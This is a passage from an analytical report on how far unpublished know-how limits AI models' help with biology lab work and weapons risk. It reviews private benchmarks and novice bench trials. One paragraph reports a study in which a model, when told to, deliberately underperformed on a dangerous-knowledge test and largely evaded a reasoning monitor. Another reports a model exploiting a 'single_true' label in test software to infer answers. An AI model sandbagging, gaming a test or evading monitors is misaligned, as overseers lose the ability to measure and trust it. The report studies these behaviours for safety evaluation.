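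Chip makers keep their manufacturing data private by choice, and can share some of it when they see enough benefit. *Artificial Intelligence with Open and Scaled Data Sharing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Bom, Davis and colleagues, describes a project from 2023 to 2025 in which a group of manufacturers merged data from their machines. They used it to train models that predict a wafer's measurements from sensor readings, so that a factory doesn't have to measure every wafer. Models trained on data from several factories were more robust than those trained on a single machine. The companies had agreed on one narrow task and kept their own products separate, which is far less than pooling their recipes.

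### Delay or prevention?

The need for unpublished know-how has delayed China's memory industry but hasn't stopped it. CXMT went from nothing to fourth place in about ten years. After getting the recipe, it needed about as long as Intel had needed to match the Japanese. Two companies are a small sample, but in both cases a rich and determined firm needed several years, even with access to much of what its rivals knew.

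Some of that protection comes from competition and has little to do with secrecy. Samsung and SK Hynix keep improving their chips, so CXMT can master one generation and still be behind. A weapon maker doesn't have to match competitors' latest products or prices, and a design that worked decades ago presumably still works. In this respect, the chip example probably leads to an overestimate of how long know-how would protect anything dangerous.

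In some ways, the delays in chip making understate how much unpublished know-how would hold back a small group. CXMT could hire dozens of people who had done the job before, run wafers around the clock and lose money for years while it learned. A few people with a laptop and a rented room can do none of this. If they needed a process as demanding as a DRAM line, the know-how that delayed CXMT by several years could stop them altogether, and a model's advice would not replace a factory to test it in.

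As with medicines, a small group might not need anything so demanding. Most of the know-how in a chip factory exists to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, and CXMT is still making high-bandwidth memory although most of it is faulty. Someone who wanted only one small batch of a product could tolerate even more waste.

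## Do models know things that were never published?

A model may have know-how that a company keeps secret, either from an obscure public source or by working it out from related knowledge. One way to test this is to ask the model about something nobody has published.

OpenAI, SecureBio and others have built tests like this in biology, and the newest models beat most of the experts who took them. It is much less clear what the scores mean for someone working in a laboratory.

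### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A model's training data may include the tests later used to evaluate it, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. When it failed to exploit the intended flaw in one task, it recalled and exploited a different published flaw in the same software. OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, and the model succeeded on 31.5% of attempts. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the perfect score, though the newer flaws may just have been harder.

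To build an uncontaminated test in biology, researchers ask working scientists to write questions about things they have done but never published. Other scientists check the questions, and a separate group of experts takes the test to show what a good score looks like. The researchers keep the questions private. If models do well on published procedures and badly on unpublished ones, secrecy is probably limiting their performance. If they do equally well on both, secrecy probably isn't limiting them, at least for that kind of material.

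A test based on unpublished data can still contain clues to its answers. One OpenAI test used a private dataset and asked a model which of five proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that only one would, but some early versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for that reason.

### What the tests contain

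For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write out protocols they had personally used, including every step, the equipment and the reagents. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change several steps significantly. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to explain what went wrong and how to fix it. After an independent review, OpenAI had 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and a score of 36.4% beat about 80% of them. OpenAI uses that score as its warning threshold.

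OpenAI built another private set of 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat. Some are the "tacit knowledge" questions that require knowing people in the field. The rest are troubleshooting questions that OpenAI meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the protocol themselves. The experts' most common answers to each question scored 80% overall, and OpenAI used that score as the threshold.

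SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each one describes a situation and lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the score that beats 80% of those virologists.

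The VCT is weaker evidence about unpublished know-how than the other two. SecureBio keeps the questions out of training data, but it describes their content as a mix of fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge, and the fundamental part is surely in textbooks.

### How well models do

The latest results are for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it scored about 61% on the VCT, up from 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April. That is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who had taken the test, as had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro before it. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer.

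Scores on rarer knowledge have been less steady. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 questions that only a handful of specialists can answer from what they know. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% a few months later. GPT-6 Astra then fell to 61.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. SecureBio described the changes in GPT-6.2 as mixed and saw no sudden jump in biological ability.

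On the Gryphon set, OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1-preview scored 67% and 69%. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra was right on about 86% of the questions it answered. This improvement is small compared with the gains in mathematics and programming over the same period.

OpenAI also gives models ProtocolQA, a test based on published protocols. The table compares it with the other tests for three models released in September 2026.

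| Test | Threshold based on experts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Gryphon set (unpublished) | 80% | 63.3% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
| ProtocolQA (published protocols) | 54% | 41.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |

Refusals count as wrong answers in the figures for Astra. OpenAI gives only one figure per test for Sol and Luna and doesn't say how it treated their refusals, so comparisons between the models are rough.

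### Does it matter that the protocols were unpublished?

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are the best pair to compare, because both involve finding a mistake in a protocol and writing a short answer. If models depended heavily on having read the protocol, they should do worse on TroubleshootingBench, but Astra scored 7 points higher on it than on ProtocolQA.

That difference could easily be chance. With 108 questions in one test and 156 in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points worse on the unpublished protocols to 19 points better. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each protocol, and a single error about the protocol may cause a model to miss all three.

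Human experts, by contrast, seem to find the unpublished test harder. The score needed to beat 80% of them was 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. If the unpublished test were equally harder for models, Astra should have scored about 18 points lower on it.

The two tests had different experts, and the mistakes in ProtocolQA are deliberately obvious while those in TroubleshootingBench are often subtle, so comparing the results doesn't show that secrecy helps models. The experts may also have used some of the common published protocols themselves, an advantage they would lose on a stranger's private version. A model trained on text about the techniques behind both versions would be less affected by the change.

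So the comparison shows no sign that keeping know-how unpublished lowers a model's score, but it can't rule out a modest effect. A better experiment would have the same scientists write matching questions about the published and private versions of one procedure, then give both sets of questions to the same experts.

Low scores also need caution because a model may be underperforming deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, and there is no particular reason to think Astra held back on ProtocolQA. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was holding back.

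### OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it uses these four tests as indicators. Astra passed the thresholds on all of them except ProtocolQA. OpenAI therefore treats the model as High as a precaution, but says laboratory studies may eventually change that conclusion.

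Astra refused many questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success. This raised Astra's score on the Gryphon set from 63.3% to 90%, on TroubleshootingBench from 48.4% to 63.5%, and on the VCT from 55.8% to 63.1%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps over earlier models mostly to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

Astra passed TroubleshootingBench and the VCT even with every refusal counted as wrong, so only its result on the Gryphon set depends on how refusals are counted. The figures imply that it refused 16 of the 60 Gryphon questions and got 38 of the other 44 right. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. That seems likely, since it got 86% of the others right, though the refused questions were presumably the most sensitive and may have been harder.

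Counting refusals as successes makes sense for a company deciding whether it needs safeguards, because it gives an upper limit on what the model might know. But quoting the resulting 90% as the model's score is misleading.

OpenAI also thinks the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning they can no longer tell better models from worse ones, and is considering retiring both. OpenAI still used TroubleshootingBench in October, in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Saturation is easy to understand for a test on which models score about 90%, but strange for one on which Astra got 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as successes. If OpenAI is right, many of the remaining questions probably have no single correct answer.

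Most of the 12 PhD scientists who took TroubleshootingBench missed more than 60% of the questions. The questions may be very hard, but a failed experiment also often has several reasonable explanations, and the question writer may have accepted only the one that was true in their own laboratory. If so, the test partly measures how well someone can guess what the writer had in mind.

Outsiders can't easily check this because the questions are private, so they have to rely on what developers publish about their methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes this reporting as a basis for public trust and outside review. If developers published the questions for everyone to inspect, the questions wouldn't stay out of the training data, but a developer could show them to a few independent reviewers.

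### Was the knowledge public after all?

One explanation for the high scores is that an unpublished protocol can contain mostly public knowledge. Scientists writing for TroubleshootingBench had to change several steps of any published procedure, so the text is new, but the reason an experiment fails may still be in a textbook, a supplier's manual or an old forum post. A brewer could write a question about a secret recipe that went wrong because of chlorine in the water, and anyone who had read about Oskar Blues could answer it.

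This explanation fits TroubleshootingBench well. Other scientists must be able to diagnose the mistakes in it from a written description, which favours familiar failures over strange ones. The explanation fits the Gryphon set less well, because OpenAI chose those questions for being obscure to outsiders. But the experts' consensus was right on 80% of them, so the answers were fairly well known within the field. Knowledge that many people share tends to get into print somewhere, even if it never appears in a methods section.

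Tests of this kind therefore provide little evidence about whether models know a single company's secrets. Chen Li-ming's former colleagues at TSMC had information that no panel of outside experts could have supplied. A biology test with equally private answers would have to come from a company's own records. OpenAI has moved some way towards this with Labwork Bench, which it built from private laboratory data and mentions in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

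### Did the model work it out?

A model could also reach an unpublished answer by reasoning, as someone who knew enough physics could have guessed that moving a brewery to a lower altitude would change the beer. In one example from SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5, a SecureBio expert described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed a series of experiments. They largely matched a follow-up study that scientists had carried out but not published. The model also correctly interpreted two figures from that study when the expert showed them to it.

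This is only one case, and the expert knew the answer while writing the question, but the result is still hard to explain by contamination. The most likely explanation is that a good scientist's next step is often fairly predictable to someone who has read the same literature.

Predicting the results of an experiment is harder. OpenAI tested Astra on unpublished measurements of how 411 small mutations affect a human protein called SHP2. It gave Astra the results for about half of the mutations and asked it to predict the rest. Astra's predictions explained about 40% of the variation in the results, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning threshold was 60%. Astra also fell short of the thresholds on two other new tests that used unpublished measurements.

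OpenAI chose those thresholds partly by surveying 14 experts. The thresholds are meant to signal a much more dangerous level of capability, so missing them doesn't mean Astra did worse than a person would. But the results suggest a limit to what models can infer. A model may be good at naming likely causes of a failure and still be unable to predict exact values that depend on how a particular protein or tank behaves. Much of the know-how in drug and chip factories consists of such values.

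OpenAI has since started a more direct test of inference, called Bio-Probe. According to the description quoted in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that were not yet public, and the model has to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. With only 21 results, a model could score very well by chance.

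A company that wants to protect its secrets has little reason to care whether a model read the answer or worked it out. The distinction matters more for predicting what models will be able to do next. Developers can't easily remove a model's ability to reason from the rest of the training data, even if they remove the document that contains the answer.

### Is the test easier than the work?

Competent virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times as high, but that doesn't make it three times as good at running a virology laboratory. The virologists often answered only some of the questions, and at work they could repeat an experiment, look more closely or ask a colleague. So a person can be good at the job and poor at the test, and presumably the reverse is also possible.

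Models may do well on multiple-choice tests by exploiting patterns in how people write true and false statements. SecureBio made a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of either model's score.

A bigger problem is that the question writer has already done part of the work by noticing that the experiment failed and reporting only the relevant details. The question also makes it clear that there is a mistake to find. A beginner would have to do all of this alone, and may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

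Anthropic's tests suggest that models are weakest at this kind of judgement. The company gives teams of people a difficult planning task and access to a model, then has graders assess their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In an exercise about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered most.

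The second weakness is close to what Collins called mismatched salience, as with the pork fat in the Russians' book. TroubleshootingBench would rarely expose it, because most of the details in its questions are there for a reason.

Anthropic's exercise is about planning new and difficult projects, so it doesn't show that Mythos would fail to help a beginner with a familiar procedure. Anthropic already assumes it could help. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's tests of the previous version, Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic's newer tests are meant to show whether a model could replace rare experts.

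OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Turner, it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, non-public information out of a version of the model without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts. The experts concluded that the model struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. OpenAI kept the detailed findings secret, so the public knows what the experts concluded about the model's creativity but not whether it revealed anything unpublished about known threats.

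### What a pass can show

Tests like these are most informative when a model fails them. A model that can't find the mistake in a clearly described experiment is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through a messy one, so in 2023 a low score would have been fairly good evidence of safety. A high score removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that the model can coach a beginner.

Tests meant to measure the same ability can also give conflicting results. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48% on the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. On BioLP-bench, another test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they scored 17% and 7%. GPT-4o's score was close to Claude's on the first test but more than double it on the second. Nobody seems to know why, which is a reason not to read much into a gap of a few points on any of these tests.

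Mowshowitz has a related complaint about Anthropic's exercise. The scores rise a little with each model, and each time Anthropic decides they are still too low to cross its next threshold. He wants to know what score would be high enough, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. OpenAI, by contrast, uses numerical thresholds that anyone can compare with the results. But beating 80% of the experts on a written test is a fairly arbitrary point for a warning, since nobody has shown that a beginner's chance of success changes there.

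These tests don't measure manual skill or a team's shared habits, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably point out. But TroubleshootingBench covers a kind of diagnosis that SecureBio's scientists estimated would take a beginner weeks to years to learn, and models now do it better than most of the PhD scientists who tried. That ability would very probably be at least some help to someone whose experiment had just failed.

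Newer models have scored higher since Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, but it is still uncertain how much this changes the real danger. Even higher scores on the same questions can't show whether a beginner would notice the right detail, describe it to the model and carry out the advice.

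## Do models help people succeed at the bench?

Putting beginners in a laboratory is the obvious way to find out whether they can notice the right detail, describe it to a model and act on the answer. Active Site, a research non-profit, did this in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn some molecular biology. It randomly assigned about half of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

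Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of participants with models completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. Models therefore made no detectable difference on the trial's main measure, though they may still have helped with parts of the work. A later study of the participants' notebooks changed the explanation of why so many participants failed.

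### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the techniques involved. They worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week. The laboratory had all the equipment they needed, but staff trained them only in safety. Staff set a goal for each task without saying how to reach it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and could watch videos and read forums but not ask anyone for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

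The model group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using models before Active Site assigned them to groups.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for three core tasks that represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. It also gives them for a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA.

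| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells (cell culture), where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. If models made no difference, chance would produce a lead this large in the success rate about 6 times in 100, which just misses the usual cut-off of 5. That calculation ignores the possibility that models do harm, and allowing for it would weaken the result. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and passed the cut-off. But leaving out people who dropped out can make two randomly chosen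 groups less comparable.

More than half of the internet group, who had neither a teacher nor a model, learned cell culture within eight weeks. Cell culture is reputed to need an experienced teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells look healthy. This result is the kind of evidence that SecureBio's spectrum of skills lacked, and it supports the view that beginners can pick up some supposedly tacit skills in weeks. Beginners found the next tasks much harder. Fewer than one in five managed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus, with or without models.

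### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core sequence, four of the 77 with models and five of the 76 without. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead.

The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval for the difference in rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better.

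The trial rules out a very large effect. When Active Site planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without models and 40.4% with them. At a true rate of 40%, about 31 people in the model group would have finished. Only 4 did, and a shortfall that large would almost never happen by chance. The fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a worrying effect is also far outside the trial's interval.

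The trial's result doesn't rule out that models doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large, so it would probably have found "no significant difference" even if the effect was real.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). The estimate for the core sequence alone was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They put the probability that models help at least a little with a typical task at 86%.

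This method uses results from tasks at which many people succeeded to steady the estimates for tasks at which few people did. That is reasonable if models help about equally with all the tasks, but they may not. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Within each task, people had to pass one step to reach the next, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps. Those 21 leads are therefore weaker evidence than leads on 21 separate tests would be. The pattern fits modest help, especially with getting started.

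Most forecasters had expected better results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with good forecasting records, to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Their optimism resembles that of the former weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed. But the groups were small, so the virologists' larger error could be due to chance.

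After seeing the results, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because one trial with mid-2025 models is weak evidence about 2030, and Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### How people used the models

Participants could have got more from the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have given a model more information than a beginner's description. People who used the models more were not detectably better at cell culture. Scores on a reasoning test predicted success at cell culture about equally well in both groups, so there is no sign that the models made up for differences in ability.

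Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits Collins's examples, in which a learner could quickly see what nobody had thought to write down. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Wrong hands or wrong advice?

The DNA task seemed to show that manual skill was the problem. Participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then assemble the pieces. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as asking for materials, and the original analysis found that 56 of them had asked for the right ones. Only 12 made the correct product, so 44 people appeared to have had a sound plan but failed at the bench.

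In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) revisited this with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants who had asked for the right pieces had also asked for wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left at most 29 people who reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

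The success rate at the hands-on step therefore goes from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The transcripts show that models often gave incorrect advice about a choice that required no manual skill, so a better model could have corrected the plan without improving anyone's lab technique.

But 41% is an upper estimate of how many people would have succeeded if everyone had started with a good plan. The 29 people who got a sound plan out of a model, or saw through a bad one, were probably more careful or more able than the others, and would probably have done better at the bench too. If all 31 people with unworkable plans would have failed even with good ones, the rate would have been 12 out of 60, or 20%. The true figure is probably between the two. Even at 41%, about 35 of the 60 would have failed with a good plan.

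The 17 who failed with a workable plan may have failed because of bad advice from a model about the bench work, as well as poor technique. The count separates bad plans from later problems but doesn't distinguish between the causes of those problems.

The reanalysis has other limits. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step partly because they expected models to be capable of getting it right, so it may be where bad advice mattered most. Their finding doesn't show that advice was the main problem in producing the virus. People without models also did slightly better on the DNA task overall than people with them, so the bad advice may have mostly replaced mistakes that beginners would have made anyway. One of the authors, Nelly Mak, already doubted the tacit knowledge barrier and had co-written SecureBio's essay on the "myth" of it. Still, the count relies on what participants wrote in their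 notebooks at the time, which is better evidence than a list of requested materials.

The researchers also found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. So both the person and the model contributed to some of the failures, when a beginner left something out and the model answered anyway.

### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gained much more in a trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026). They gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were of about the same generation as those Active Site used. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models, and people with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

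The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. This appears to be an odds ratio, since the paper labels its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) that way. Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 17% is about 1 to 5. The ratio of the accuracies is nearer three and a half, which is still a much larger gain than Active Site's pooled estimate.

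The difference most likely arises because a model can supply the whole answer to a written problem, while a person still has to carry out the lab work. On written problems, models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so some novices would have done better to copy the model's answer.

But choosing the DNA pieces in Active Site's trial was also computer work, and the models often misled people there, so the contrast between the studies is not simply one of computer versus bench. Zhang and colleagues gave people well-defined problems one at a time, whereas Active Site's participants had to work out what the problem was while learning several other skills. Users' existing skills may matter too. The largest gain in the computer study, from 17% to 78%, was on a coding task that the researchers gave only to people who could already program.

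On one set of tasks, a long design problem, people with models did no better than people without them. The group with models scored 53% and the other group 58%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the most important published paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model, because nobody needed to search for the paper. If they are right, much of the help models give on such a task is in finding the right document. But this result is weak evidence for a general rule, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

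### Smaller trials

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. They had three days to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the o1 group and three in the internet group.

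Even that overstates the difference. The researchers failed to find the protein in one finished sample from each group, which left three successes against two. Experts had also helped anyone who got stuck, so the figures do not measure what the participants could have done alone. Both people whose samples failed had passed every earlier check, so passing those checks did not guarantee success.

While preparing the pilot, the team first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1, which gave written answers, seemed to solve this, although people complained that its long answers slowed the work down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, argues that a confident mistake can waste hours at the bench and may tempt people to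 improvise unsafely.

The Los Alamos team concluded that studies like theirs should focus on how models help or mislead people and worry less about statistical significance. Active Site's notebooks partly support this, since they were more informative than the comparison of four finishers with five. But even a good description of ten people cannot show whether the difference between three successes and two came from the model's help or from chance.

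Developers' own trials have mostly ended with a written plan. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift and contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. That was a sensible precaution, but a trial this small can't reliably estimate the effect, and a grader can't tell from a plan whether its author could carry it out. Anthropic's more recent exercise with Mythos 5.2 also ended in written reports. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hands-on pilot by Anthropic, one of a few that were short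 or had ten people or fewer.

In 2024, OpenAI and RAND each found no significant advantage for people with models over people with the internet alone (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Both studies assessed written work and used models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

Bench trials go out of date almost as quickly. Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review still relies on Active Site's trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. One of that trial's senior authors, writing for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while participants were working. He proposes running trials about every six months to check whether written tests are still a good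 guide.

### Can a beginner recognise bad advice?

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had already given reasons to expect disappointing results at the bench. She argues that people without enough knowledge of a field cannot judge whether a model's guidance is right, and that even perfect instructions would not give them the skill to carry out the work or adjust it to local conditions.

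Active Site's notebooks support the first part of this, since many people took an unworkable plan to the bench. Overconfidence was common in the computer study too. When people with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. 83% had tried to check what the models told them, so they were not simply careless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter malicious users better than refusals do, which would only work if beginners usually failed to notice the errors.

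But people with only the internet were also overconfident. When they were certain, they were right about 35% of the time. In the same study, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, presumably because the models knew more than they did. A beginner who cannot judge advice can still benefit from following it, as most patients do with a doctor. Being unable to judge advice matters less when the advice is rarely wrong.

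This is why SecureBio and RAND put so much weight on newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. Even a small improvement can matter a lot when one decision depends on another. If a beginner follows ten pieces of advice without catching any mistakes, raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the chance that all ten are right from about 35% to about 90%. Real mistakes are not independent, and some can be corrected later, but a trial with 2025 models could still be a poor guide to the effect of newer models.

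Newer models are still much less reliable on open-ended problems. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best model met only about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge, but a beginner would be unlikely to know which hint to give.

The experiment can also expose bad advice. Active Site's participants could send off their assembled DNA and find out within a day whether it was correct, so they could detect a mistake without judging the model's reasoning. This should have helped a lot, since noticing mistakes makes a big difference in a long process. Yet 27 people were still using the wrong pieces in their last attempt. Some may never have got as far as sending a sample. Others may have known that they had failed but blamed their technique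 when the plan was at fault.

Better advice does not answer the second part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed. The other 12 were beginners who succeeded after a few weeks of practice, so some beginners could learn the necessary skill. Repeating the trial with current models would show how many of the failures were due to the advice. Until someone does, the claim that newer models would produce much more uplift at the bench remains a prediction, though a reasonable one given their better answers.

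### The case for testing trained people

Critics also object that novices may be the wrong people to study in these trials. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about experts, who can fit a model's suggestions into work they already understand and discard the wrong ones. A commenter on *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the trial, suggested recruiting large groups of doctoral students or postdocs.

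Someone who needs help with only one step out of ten will finish if a model supplies it, but a person who needs help with every step will probably still fail. A trial of novices could therefore show almost no effect on completion even if the same model would make a large difference to a competent technician who was stuck.

Skilled people may instead do so well without a model that it adds little except speed. Active Site's data showed no detectable link between earlier biology experience and how much models helped. But nearly everyone in that comparison was a beginner, so it is weak evidence about graduates.

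Some trained people have succeeded with AI help. Chan and colleagues cite CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that supported junior researchers in successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that the system was usable, but measuring uplift would require comparing those researchers with similar ones who worked without it.

Trials with experts are harder to run. The METR post notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the work is new, and that dangerous subjects need more oversight. Active Site says its method could be extended to doctoral students and to practical skills in chemistry. For now, the best evidence from the bench is about novices, who may be neither the most dangerous users nor the ones models help most.

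### No trial used a company's secrets

None of these trials tested proprietary industrial know-how or scale-up. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, divided the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants did not have to join the stages into one continuous process or produce more than small samples. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that assessments of new technology usually stop at this early stage, before later stages bring new contamination risks.

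The techniques were also public. Five people completed Active Site's core sequence using only the internet, so they must have found the necessary information there or learned it through practice. Even so, most of the others failed. The trials therefore measured how much a model helps people use published knowledge, which is a different problem from copying a drug company's or memory-chip maker's unpublished process.

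The uplift could be larger or smaller in a trial built around a company's unpublished process. People with only the internet would find little of use, so a model that could infer even part of the process might give its users a large advantage. If the model could not infer any of it, both groups would have to work out the process through their own experiments.

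## What changes when a model is trained on private data?

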